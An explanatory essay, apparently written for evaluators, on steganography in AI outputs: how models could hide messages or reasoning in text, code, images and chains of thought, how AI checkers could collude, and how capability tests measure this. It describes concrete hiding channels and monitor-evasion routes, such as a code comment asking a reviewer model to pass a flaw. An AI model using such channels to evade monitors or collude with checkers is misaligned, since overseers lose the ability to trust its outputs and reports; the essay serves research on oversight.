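# Steganography in AI systems and the evaluation of their outputs

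## What steganography is and where it could occur in AI outputs

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that nobody notices it. The word is Greek for "covered writing". Ross Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* retells the story of the Greeks who learned of Xerxes' intentions from a message underneath the wax of a writing tablet. Digital files can also hide messages. According to Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, the Russian spies whom the FBI arrested near New York in 2010 had been hiding their reports in the pixels of dull images on public websites.

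Open research on steganography goes back to the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can coordinate only by letter, and the warden reads every letter and passes on the ones he finds innocent. He allows this because he hopes to slip in a forged letter that one of them will believe. The prisoners can't mention the escape, and they can't write in cipher because a page of gibberish would land them both in solitary confinement. They must write letters that the warden can read in full and find harmless, but that carry an additional message for the other prisoner. Simmons called such a route a subliminal channel.

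Simmons's own solution left the wording of the letters unchanged. Because the prisoners feared forgeries, the warden let them attach a check code to each letter to prove who had sent it. As Simmons later summarised in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, if the code is *r* bits long, the prisoners can use *l* of those bits for a hidden message and the other *r* − *l* to detect forgeries. As Anderson tells it, the puzzle arose when the US and the USSR wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each government had to work out what else the other's sensors might secretly transmit in their reports.

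An AI system whose output somebody checks is in much the same position as one of those sensors. The *sender* is the system that hides the message, the *receiver* is whoever can read it, and the *evaluator* is the person or program that judges the output without being able to read the hidden message. The *cover* is the ordinary-looking text, image, code or data that carries the message. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) draws the same parallel, with an auditor in the warden's place. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), software, a human or a mixture of the two can fill that role.

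Some wardens alter messages instead of only reading them. Anderson's example is an American postal censor in the Second World War who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and then had to deal with the reply, "is father dead or deceased?" The modern counterpart is *paraphrasing*, in which another model rewords an output while keeping its meaning.

The sender and receiver share a *key*, a secret or convention that the evaluator lacks. Anderson borrows from cryptography the cautious assumption that the warden knows the general method, so only the key protects the message. Schroeder de Witt (2023), in *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, told AI researchers a version of the puzzle in which the prisoners knew each other from the crime and had swapped a key before their arrest. AI systems may not need to exchange a key beforehand. Anderson showed that a sender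 can use a key the receiver has published openly, at least against a warden who only reads the messages. Motwani and colleagues point to conventions so obvious that two reasoners would each choose them independently. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that agents with no agreed code could come to share one just by working together repeatedly. So an evaluator cannot rule out a key by showing that two systems never had a chance to exchange one.

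The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, the prisoners intend to deceive the warden, whereas Motwani and colleagues argue that secret collusion could emerge without any intent to deceive, as a by-product of training towards a badly specified goal. Second, the puzzle doesn't assume that the warden is less capable than the prisoners, whereas writers on *superintelligence* (an AI system far more able than the best humans in nearly every field) worry about an overseer who is far less capable than the system. They treat this as part of the informed oversight problem, which is how to judge the work of a system that knows more than its judge.

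### Why generated text has room for a message

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. Often, several tokens would fit. The reader sees only the one picked and has little reason to wonder about the others.

Anderson's pair of "can" and "is able to" is a harmless example. Suppose two colleagues agree that "can" means yes and "is able to" means no. One then emails the other either "The supplier can deliver on Friday" or "The supplier is able to deliver on Friday". Any reader learns the same fact about the supplier from either version, but the recipient also learns a yes or a no, which is one bit of information. A third person would find nothing in the sentence to object to.

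Anderson calls a set of messages with the same meaning an equivalence class. A perfect data compressor would keep one message from each class and discard the rest as redundant. Anderson argues that prisoners with such a compressor could run it backwards on an encrypted message and get a sensible letter, which the warden would have to pass. This remains hypothetical for human writing, because nobody can simulate the statistics of human text exactly, as the cryptographer Christian Cachin told Scientific American. Text from a language model is different because a sender with access to the model can look up the exact probabilities behind it.

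The amount of room varies a great deal with the task. "What is 17 times 6?" has one right answer and a few ways of phrasing it, while a request for a week's holiday itinerary has an enormous number of acceptable answers. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, picked one of their test tasks because its answers consist of many arbitrary choices, and it was the task on which models learned to conceal a computation most easily. (The greatest number of hidden bits an output can carry is its *capacity*, which can be estimated.)

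The choices that carry hidden information don't have to be choices of words. Code contains many decisions that don't affect what a program does. IBM once used the order in which a program saved and restored its registers, the processor's small internal stores, as evidence against pirates who had copied it. A mapmaker who reduces a large map to a small one has to decide which wiggles of the coastline to keep, and those decisions can carry information too. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) showed that a model's written reasoning can carry information in the pattern of its steps as well as in its vocabulary. Answers, working notes, code, images, training data and the messages that AI agents send one another are therefore all possible covers.

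### Who could be reading

Another AI system is the receiver that most resembles the second prisoner. Motwani and colleagues use "secret collusion" to mean that two or more agents use steganography to hide from their overseers what their exchanges are really about. This requires one model's output to become another's input, which is now common.

Another copy of the same model would be better able than other readers to decode a hidden message. Two copies have identical parameters (the numbers set during training), so both can use an encoding convention stored there without exchanging keys. A model writes for such a reader when it leaves a summary or a code comment for its next session. An evaluator who uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work also gives the output to such a reader, and in the worst case the checking copy is the intended recipient of a hidden message.

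The receiver of a hidden message can also be the model that wrote it. Many models write a *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and evaluators read it for signs of trouble. Each new token depends on the preceding text, so an early choice of phrase can influence the final answer. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, describe how a model could record an intermediate result by choosing between phrasings that a user would find equally good. The model would later recover that result and use it to reach a more accurate answer than it could have without the intermediate step. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes this as a model passing information to "its future self", and distinguishes it from communication between two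 models.

The receiver can also be a model trained on the output. Developers often train one model to imitate the outputs of another, which is called *distillation*. The trained model doesn't have to decode a message explicitly, because training pulls it towards whatever regularities the data contain, including ones the evaluator missed. The effect may appear long after the evaluator has approved the data.

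Last, the recipient of a hidden message could be a human accomplice. Motwani and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has seen confidential investment information and reveals it to a user in text that gets past the output monitor. The user simply sees this as help.

### What steganography is not

Encryption hides the content of a message but leaves the message visible. "Steganography hides the presence of the message," Cachin told Scientific American. Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return chains of thought to their customers as encrypted blocks. This is encryption without steganography, because customers know the blocks are there. The encryption is meant to keep customers from reading them, though researchers have found a way around it. A careful sender would encrypt a message first and then hide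 the result, so that an evaluator who found the hidden material would still be unable to read it.

Watermarking is closely related to steganography. A watermark lets its owner establish where an output came from, and language model watermarks typically work by slightly shifting word probabilities. The methods are so similar that Roger and Greenblatt turned two published watermarks into steganography schemes for their tests. The difference lies in who hides the information and why. Margaret Thatcher reportedly became so irritated by cabinet leaks that she had the government's word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words, so that she could trace a leaked document to the disloyal minister. Like Thatcher, a developer who watermarks a model's text is an overseer hiding information to trace where the text came from. A regular statistical pattern in a model's outputs may therefore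 be the developer's watermark, so it makes sense for an evaluator to ask the developer about it before suspecting the model.

Some covert channels lie outside the output. A system could signal through the time it takes to reply or through traces it leaves in a shared folder, and even a close reading of its answer would not reveal the signal. Agents have already used such a channel, though with little subtlety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages through a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

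*Encoded reasoning* is harder to separate from steganography, partly because the literature uses the term in conflicting ways. Roger and Greenblatt reserve it for reasoning that a model hides by steganography, and Anwar and colleagues treat "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning as synonyms. Schulz and colleagues apply it to reasoning that is illegible and not disguised as ordinary text. A broad definition works best, in which encoded reasoning is reasoning carried by features of a chain of thought other than its plain meaning, which the model can use and a reader cannot. Under that definition, encoded reasoning counts as steganography only when the text also looks ordinary.

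Schulz and colleagues also distinguish hidden messaging from hidden reasoning, which is important for judging the risk. To pass on a hidden message, such as a number it has been given, a model only has to write it into the cover text. To reason in hidden form, it has to repeatedly write down an intermediate result, read it back and compute the next one from it, all in text that appears to be about something else. They found that models learn hidden messaging far more readily than hidden reasoning, and as of September 2026 they knew of no production model in which anyone had observed hidden reasoning.

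An explanation can also leave out the model's real reasons without containing a hidden message. Suppose a model recommends a job candidate because the user evidently likes her, but writes three paragraphs about her qualifications. Researchers call this an unfaithful chain of thought. The real reason stays in the model's internal computation and does not appear in the text in any form, so even an evaluator who had every decoding key would find nothing to decode. The recommendation may still be just as misleading as one that contains a hidden message.

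Finally, a model's wording may drift during training until it resembles a foreign language, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes. The paper cites evaluations of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which had begun to use familiar terms with its own meanings. It also considers reasoning that is too advanced for the reader to follow, as a proof in a very abstract branch of mathematics is for most people. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, classes compressed grammar, mixed languages and private jargon as "linguistic drift" and suggests that people stop calling them steganography. That seems right, since steganography is meant to go unnoticed and visibly strange text draws attention. Strange text can still be encoded reasoning, though. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a baffling passage from o3 and leave open whether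 it was an attempt to encode reasoning or a harmless quirk. They also point out that text that looks entirely normal can contain a hidden message.

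## Why writers on superintelligence worry about hidden messages

Writers on AI safety worried about hidden messages years before language models could write fluent text. Their worry rests on four arguments, which concern confinement, oversight, collusion and the side effects of training. The arguments have different premises, so someone who rejects one still has to answer the other three.

### The confinement problem

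The oldest argument began with *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the program to do its job and return the result only to him. The program may do the job badly, and the customer can then complain about the incorrect results. But if it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign that it has done so.

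Some ways for data to escape are crude, such as a file that the program's owner collects later. The bill is harder to deal with, because the owner has to receive one. Suppose a company runs its payroll through the program and expects to pay between $100 and $110. The program can charge any of about a thousand amounts in that range, to the cent, without anyone objecting. Choosing one of them conveys about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is enough to tell the owner roughly what the chief executive earns. Lampson thought that restrictions on the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

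He proposed a rule called masking, under which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. This could work for a bill. The owner publishes the prices, the customer works out what he owes, and the program can only accept or refuse the job. Companies already buy from one another this way when they send purchase orders.

Masking doesn't work for a system whose product is an answer, because an evaluator who could specify the exact answer in advance would have no reason to ask the question. Somebody has to receive the answer, and the system decides its exact form.

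In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) extended the problem to a superintelligent program sealed off from the world by its keepers, taking up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to stop such a system from leaking. His account for a more general audience, *The AI containment problem*, keeps Lampson's distinction between legitimate and covert channels. The text terminal through which the keepers talk to the AI is a legitimate channel, while the processor's cooling fan becomes a covert one if the AI can use it to send Morse code.

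Writers on superintelligence argue that people who confine such a system still want answers from it, so they have to leave at least one channel open. The system would be far better than they are at finding unforeseen uses for that channel, so they couldn't be confident that an answer contained only what they read in it, even if they had blocked every other channel. Yampolskiy thinks long-term confinement is unlikely to succeed and offers his protocol as a way to give researchers a little more time.

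Alfonseca et al., in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, go further and argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They assume that a superintelligence will contain a program able to run every other program, on input that could be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating that program, which they argue is impossible in theory and in practice. Their argument applies only to a complete guarantee about everything the system might cause, and counting how many different answers a program can give doesn't require predicting its behaviour.

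The best reply to the confinement argument also relies on counting the possible answers. Lampson suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage could limit the amount instead of trying to eliminate it. In slides that credit Yampolskiy, Babcock describes the strictest policy of this kind, which is to ask the AI a small number of multiple-choice questions. Four questions with four options each allow eight bits in total, however clever the system is. The policy makes the AI less useful, because a system that may only tick boxes can't explain a proof or write a program, and some writers argue that even one bit can do great harm. Still, it shows that the confinement argument is about how much can leak, so an evaluator who asks for a long report accepts much more risk than one who asks for a yes or a no.

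Partial containment can also be useful. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wanted containers that would let researchers study an AI with some protection against leaks, manipulation of staff and attacks from inside. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates systems that only answer questions as "strictly safer than general AIs" but not particularly safe, since people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering or may come to depend on the machine. A confined AI can do harm through a persuasive argument in plain English, without any hidden message, so an evaluator who has ruled out steganography still has to consider how the visible text may affect its readers.

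### The informed oversight problem

Rewarding a system for clean outputs could fail to train it out of hiding messages. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, explains why and refers readers to posts on the same problem by Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field.

In the basic set-up, an agent A produces an output, an overseer B scores it, and the score is A's reward. A learns to produce whatever scores well. This gives B what it wants only if the scores are good estimates from A's point of view, meaning roughly that A can't predict where B will misjudge an output. This condition may fail even if B is smarter than A, because A may have considered things while producing the output that B never did.

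Suppose B wants A to make pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but can't tell them from pictures that do. B then has to give both kinds the same score, so the score gives A no reason to prefer clean pictures. If a hidden message is useful to A in some other way, A has a reason to include one.

Taylor also gives two versions of the problem that are easier to analyse. Both use a one-way function, here called O, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A standard example is SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random.

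In one version, B wants strings of the form O(111x). To make one, A picks some x, puts 111 in front of it and applies O. The 111 is arbitrary and just marks out a particular set of inputs. B can't run O backwards, so B can't tell from a string y alone whether A made it this way. But A can easily prove it by revealing x. B then computes O(111x) and sees that the result equals y, and A gets the reward.

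In the other version, B wants strings that are *not* equal to O(111x) for any short x. An honest A picks 256 bits at random. If "short" means 100 bits, at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are forbidden, so a random string is almost certain to be acceptable. A dishonest A picks a random short x and sends O(111x). B sees a random-looking string in both cases and would have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ values of x to tell which it received. This time the honest agent has nothing to reveal, and the dishonest agent can also claim to have picked the bits at random.

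Hidden messages are harder to oversee than a lot of other work that is difficult to check. The overseer, B, may struggle to check a partial sudoku solution because B's own solution may be different, but the AI system, A, can show that the partial solution is right by giving B the rest of the grid. A has no equivalent way to show that a cat picture contains no hidden message. A reply on Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that in the steganography case there is a proof that an output is bad, but no short proof that it is good. The proof that it is bad is the hidden message itself, which anyone who finds it can show to others.

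Taylor considered two solutions. The first is to let B see A's thoughts as well as its output, so that B can use everything A knows. This would work if B understood how A thinks, but Taylor wanted a method that didn't require knowledge of A's mental architecture. Today's evaluators can read a model's chain of thought, but the model writes that text too and can hide messages in it, just as it can in the answer. The second solution is to reward A for generating its string in a provably random way, for example by having B roll dice and A use the results. This works for random strings, but Taylor doubted that it would work for very different problems. Most of the choices in a legal opinion or a piece of software are supposed to depend on the task, so a model can't make them by rolling dice.

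The reply on Arbital suggests that the real question is how to elicit the arguments *against* an output. Because A also chooses the output, rewarding A for supplying these arguments would teach it to choose outputs about which there is a lot to say, whether or not they are the best ones.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed to compensate for rare detection with heavier penalties. If B catches a hidden message with probability *p* and the penalty is *c*/*p*, A loses *c* on average, the same as if B always caught it and the penalty were *c*. If B catches one message in a thousand, the penalty must be a thousand times as large. Saunders assumes that B can describe a set of possible hints, at least one of which would expose the concealment, and that A understands the modified rewards correctly. B also has to estimate *p*, which Saunders lists as an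 open problem. In practice, *p* must be well above zero. If B guesses one value of x in the example above, its chance of being right is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and no training process can apply a penalty 2¹⁰⁰ times the usual size.

Christiano later added a note that informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem. The cat-picture argument doesn't depend on that judgement about priorities, but it has two limits. It assumes that B can't tell the two kinds of picture apart at all, whereas an overseer who is right slightly more often than chance can give clean pictures a slightly higher average score. It also shows only that reward can't discourage hiding, and gives no reason to think that A would start hiding messages.

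### Collusion among AI checkers

People can't read everything that AI systems write, so developers increasingly have other AI systems check it. According to the collusion argument, this may fail because the system under review could hide a message to the checker in the text it writes. For example, one model could write a program with a deliberate flaw and word a comment in the code so that the model reviewing it recognises a request to let the flaw through. The reviewer might comply, perhaps because it expects the same favour in return. A human who read both the program and the review would see code that looks clean and a favourable report. Roger and Greenblatt worry that this kind of communication would let AIs use strategies for seizing power that they could not otherwise follow.

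Some people have concluded that any group of superintelligent AIs would end up acting as one, which would make it pointless to have them check each other. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, disagrees. He set out his reasons in the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, returned to them in 2022 and restated them in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

Drexler argues that collusion needs favourable conditions and that designers can withhold them. Collusion is easy for a few similar actors who communicate freely, interact repeatedly, can see what the others do and all know that they are in this position, especially if the scheme can survive a defector or two. Designers can make it hard by using many varied systems with opposing tasks, narrow channels between them, one decision each and little shared knowledge of their circumstances, above all if a single defector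 can expose the plan. Developers often have ordinary reasons to do this. They get better answers when several different systems compete to propose them and several others look for faults, and more stable results from fixed models that start each problem afresh. In the organisation Drexler envisages, some AIs propose plans, people choose among them with advice from AIs that compete to find problems, and separate systems carry out the work and monitor it.

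Using more AI critics can make a cover-up less likely, but how much less depends on how independently they decide. Suppose ten critics examine a flawed plan and each has a one-in-five chance of reporting the flaw instead of joining a cover-up. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With thirty critics, it falls to about 0.1%. But if the critics are copies of one model and always decide alike, the probability is 80% however many there are.

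Real AI checkers will fall between those extremes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of the people they replace. Commenters on Drexler's 2022 version raised similar doubts. One pointed out that copies of a model may have no reason to defect against each other, that language models share a great deal of knowledge because they learn from much of the same text, and that it would be hard to restrict communication between models deployed on the internet. Drexler replied that designers should sometimes treat any number of copies as a single source of information, which fits the calculation but means that an evaluator can't count ten approvals from one model as ten opinions.

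A broader objection is that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people could all do better by cooperating, it seems rash to assume that a human designer can prevent it. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes one theoretical route to such an alliance. Poor reasoners go wrong in many different ways, but good reasoners should become more alike, because a given situation and goal have a correct action. Superintelligent AIs could then predict one another well enough to coordinate. The post describes this route as plausible but unnecessary, arguing that AIs with conflicting goals would have common-sense reasons to ally anyway.

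Drexler replied that his critics had misunderstood what they needed to show. He claims that *some* arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, so describing one that would fail does not refute him. He said that dismissing the whole approach would require something like a theorem. One critic conceded that no such theorem was likely and that there must be some possible set of twenty superintelligences in which one would betray the others. This critic thought the harder question was whether present training methods could produce such a set before somebody built something more dangerous. Another commenter accepted Drexler's case for large, carefully designed groups but expected collusion to become almost certain between two sufficiently capable AIs in a debate.

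One of Drexler's conditions is that information should flow only through limited channels, but a hidden message travels inside a channel that the designer has approved. A designer who lets one model send another a list of bugs also permits anything else the list can carry. Hidden messages could also tell the systems about their circumstances, which would undermine the condition that they lack shared knowledge. Drexler's other conditions would remain. He did not claim to have closed this gap, and he said that how to train against steganography was an interesting question. However, if good reasoners can coordinate by predicting one another, they don't need to exchange messages at all. Their verdict could then be false even if an evaluator searched their exchanges and correctly found nothing hidden.

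### Hiding without intent

These arguments are most alarming if the AI has a motive for hiding something. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) described a system that hid information without such a motive. The system used CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style into another, and had learned to translate between aerial photographs and maps from about a thousand examples of each.

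The system consists of a network F, which turns a photograph into a map, and a network G, which turns a map into a photograph. Training pushes F to produce maps that look like real ones. It also penalises any difference between a photograph *x* and G(F(*x*)), the photograph that G reconstructs from F's map of *x*.

An ordinary map can't satisfy the second goal. It doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. Yet the system restored such details. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. F's map showed that area as solid grey, but the photograph that G made from the map had the dots in their original positions. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the map, they found fine variations in areas that look empty to the naked eye.

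To find out where the information was, the researchers damaged the map and watched what happened to the reconstruction. Random noise of about three steps on the 256-step brightness scale, too faint for people to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph nearly as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some image detail to shrink the file, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied more smoothly across the image had little effect, although smooth variation is what a person sees as the map. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal on top of the visible map.

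Meanwhile, the second network, G, had become better at detecting the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues could make G produce a photograph they chose by adding a faint signal to virtually any map, and the signal they needed became weaker as training went on. They describe this as cooperation, in which F learned to write the signal while G learned to respond to it. The two networks developed their own key, without a person supplying one, because training rewarded them for recovering detail and penalised the map only for looking wrong.

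The general argument has three premises: an output has spare room, extra information in that room improves the system's reward, and the evaluator penalises only what it can see. If all three hold, training will tend to produce hidden information even if the system has no goal of hiding anything. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* applies this argument to language models that reason in writing, and explicitly distinguishes this effect from deception. Suppose human raters prefer short, correct answers. Any habit of phrasing that helps a model reach correct answers will earn it higher ratings, and the raters will never notice the habit, because they are not looking for it.

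CycleGAN was an unusually favourable case for hidden messages. Its training goal required details that a map leaves out, and the two networks learned together, so training could adjust each of them directly to suit the other. A language model that learns from ratings gets much cruder feedback, which makes whole answers more or less likely without identifying the phrase that helped. The evidence from language models is accordingly more limited. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* describes encoded reasoning as the most dangerous kind of unfaithful reasoning, because it undermines the monitoring of chains of thought, but reports that the few attempts to elicit it had produced only rudimentary or one-bit hiding. The premise about what the evaluator penalises does have support, though. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*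 recounts that when researchers trained models not to mention a particular form of cheating, the cheating continued and the reasoning behind it became obscure.

Chu and colleagues also proposed, but had not yet tried, giving the map an additional channel where F could store the leftover details openly, which would remove the need to hide them. The practical lesson for evaluators is that a task that requires more information than the permitted output can openly hold creates pressure to hide the rest.

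### The dispute over the word "steganography"

Some researchers object to calling this steganography. When Fabien Roger published experiments on whether one of Anthropic's models hid reasoning in its wording, a reader commented that the word is misleading. The model would be using whatever freedom its text allowed to get better results, often in ways that wouldn't occur to a person, rather than choosing an obscure code to keep a secret. For example, a model might write more words than it needs because every additional token gives it more computation, and those words would help it without carrying any message.

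Roger largely agreed. He said that "encoded reasoning" might be the better term for this reason, and that the experiments to look for it would be the same under either name. He also thought that small departures from the plain meaning of words mattered much less than whether a model could have thoughts independent of what its chain of thought appeared to be about.

Another critic complains that researchers use the word "steganography" for things that anybody can read. A model that describes a loan applicant in a slanted way is biased, but readers can see the bias in the text. The critic finds hardly any convincing examples of disguised messages in chains of thought.

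An evaluator shouldn't infer a motive from a hidden signal, as the reader who commented on Roger's experiments rightly said. CycleGAN's signal was hidden, but there was no plan behind it. An unplanned signal may also be easier to remove. JPEG compression destroyed CycleGAN's signal, which nothing in training had prepared for compression, whereas a sender that expected interference could prepare for it.

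### What an evaluator stands to lose

If the confinement argument holds, an evaluator who has read an answer and found it harmless can vouch for what an ordinary reader would learn from it, but not for what a reader with the key might learn. The evaluator can still judge whether the answer is correct and useful. If the informed oversight argument also holds, the developer can't solve this problem by training the system on the evaluator's verdicts, because those verdicts don't distinguish outputs that contain hidden messages from outputs that don't.

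If the collusion argument holds, the evaluator can no longer treat the checkers as independent. A second model's approval normally adds evidence because that model might have rejected the output. It adds little or nothing if the two models have colluded, or if they are similar enough to reach the same false verdict without colluding.

If a model hid information in its reasoning without intending to, an evaluator could no longer rely on the visible reasoning. A chain of thought could read as a sensible route to the answer while the model did part of the real work through features of the wording that no reader would notice. This argument makes the fewest assumptions of the four. It requires only spare room in the text and a reward for using it, not a superintelligence, an accomplice or a wish to deceive, so evaluators can test it on current models more readily than the other three.

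## Finding out whether a model can hide messages

The most direct way to find out whether a model can hide messages is to ask it to hide one. A tester gives the model a short secret and an ordinary task, such as planning a week in Lisbon, and asks it to hide the secret in its answer. Another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, then tries to read the secret from the text. This is a capability evaluation, so it measures what the model can do on request and doesn't show whether it would hide messages unasked.

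The test has to separate three abilities, because each creates a different risk. A model that can hide a supplied message in a text could leak data or signal to an accomplice. A model that can read such messages could collude with the sender, which is a problem if a developer uses it to check other models. A model that can do useful reasoning in hidden content could work out a plan while its chain of thought appears to be about something else.

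### Placing a message and reading one

Many studies record only whether the reader recovered the message, but a text can contain a message that the reader fails to recover. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write 7,200 texts, each meant to encode a supplied message using one of six rules. Each model then tried to recover the messages from its own texts. A fixed program that knew each message also checked whether it could reconstruct it from the wording. In 168 texts the program succeeded where the model had failed, so a tester who relied only on the model's reading would have wrongly doubted that those texts contained the message.

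Models also differ widely in how well they read hidden messages. When all three models read the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Much of the difficulty lay in finding the signal. On a set of 72 texts, instructions on where to look raised Haiku's score from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30. Given the correct symbols, GPT-5.4-mini rebuilt all 72 messages. A real accomplice would have the instructions on where to look, so a tester who leaves them out may badly underestimate how well a model can read hidden messages.

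A successful decoding can also mislead, because the model may have guessed part of the message. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message changed by one character. Gemini returned the original message for 44 of them and the edited message for four. When they replaced the whole message, however, Gemini returned the new one for 48 of 49 texts. It probably recovered most of the letters and guessed the rest. If so, testers who want to measure how well a model reads hidden text should use random strings, which it can't complete by guessing.

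### The October 2026 image test

Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, tested images instead of text. They supplied 50 short messages and asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to draw an image hiding each one, using any method it chose. Fable draws by writing code that specifies the shape, position and colour of every object, so it has many choices to work with. A new session of Fable then received only a screenshot, without the code or any scheme agreed in advance, and had to say whether the image contained a message and what it was.

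*Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Fable read 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read 44. With 50 images, the 95% ranges are roughly 65–87% for Fable and 76–94% for Astra, which overlap too much to establish that Astra is the better reader. It matters more that a model from another company could read the messages at all.

Fable's predictability may help explain it. Kezin and colleagues found that 33 of the 50 images relied on the same visual feature and that all 50 fell into five families. Motwani and colleagues had suggested that two reasoners might independently settle on an obvious convention, which is more or less what happened here. But if Astra can work out a convention from a screenshot, so can an evaluator with access to Astra. If we cautiously assume that only a key protects a message, these messages had very little protection.

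An evaluator still has to suspect that an image hides a message. The readers in this test were told to look for hidden messages and could use Python to examine the images, so the 88% rate doesn't show how often a routine review would catch such an image. Dellinger reports that one user who tried the researchers' example image needed fairly leading prompts before either model found the message.

Models in earlier studies needed more help. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) found only rudimentary abilities, which improved markedly when the models were told explicitly how to encode messages. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski and colleagues, July 2025) found that models could pass short messages unnoticed only with extra help, such as a private scratchpad and an agreed scheme. The models in that study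 had to get text past a monitor, which is harder than drawing a picture for a willing reader, so comparing their results with Fable's isn't a reliable way to measure progress.

### Reasoning inside hidden content

In all of these tests, the tester gave the model the message to hide. The ability to hide reasoning is harder to measure because the model has to work out the content itself.

Suppose a model has to multiply 3,847 by 6,129 while writing a soup recipe, and then gives the right product. It may have stored partial results in the recipe, or it may have done the multiplication in its internal computation. In the second case, the recipe either didn't help or helped only by being long, since extra tokens give a model more computation regardless of their content.

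Researchers use *filler tokens*, meaningless text that takes the place of a model's written reasoning, to test whether the extra length alone improves its answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced models' reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest original chain. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that on certain tasks models could do as well with filler as with written reasoning, although they needed special training to use the filler.

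Many newer models benefit without that training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models that had to answer immediately, with and without a fixed filler sequence. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%, and on multi-step arithmetic from 45.8% to 57.0%. Other models gained nothing, and a few did slightly worse. The filler was the same for every question, so it couldn't have contained any information about the answer. If a tester compared Opus 4.5's accuracy with a recipe to its accuracy with no text, they might attribute a ten-point gain to reasoning hidden in the recipe, even if the recipe contained none.

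The relevant measure is therefore the model's accuracy when it reasons in hidden form minus its accuracy with filler of the same length. Only a positive difference suggests that the *content* of the hidden reasoning helped.

*NEST*, an evaluation first published in February 2026 and later revised, was built around this comparison. It tested models from earlier generations up to the frontier of the time on arithmetic and mathematical problems, which they had to solve while writing about something else. It compared the results with those from filler and from ordinary written reasoning, which gives an idea of how much a model gains when it can work openly.

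Four scorers judged each attempt. The first checked whether the answer to the hidden task was correct. The second checked whether the required sequence was in the text, because a model that ignored the instruction and solved the task internally would otherwise look good at hiding messages. The third recorded whether a monitor noticed anything, because a visible code isn't steganography. The fourth counted refusals, so that they weren't mistaken for inability.

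Frontier models could embed a sequence that the tester gave them. When they had to work out the sequence and embed it at the same time, they did not do significantly better than the filler baseline. Schulz and colleagues found the same difference in training.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small effect. With 200 problems in each condition and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so a real gain of four or five points would usually go undetected. *NEST* is good evidence against a large benefit from hidden reasoning in the models it covered, and weaker evidence against a small one. It also found that the floor for embedding a given sequence rose from one model generation to the next, so one of the two components was improving even though the combination still failed.

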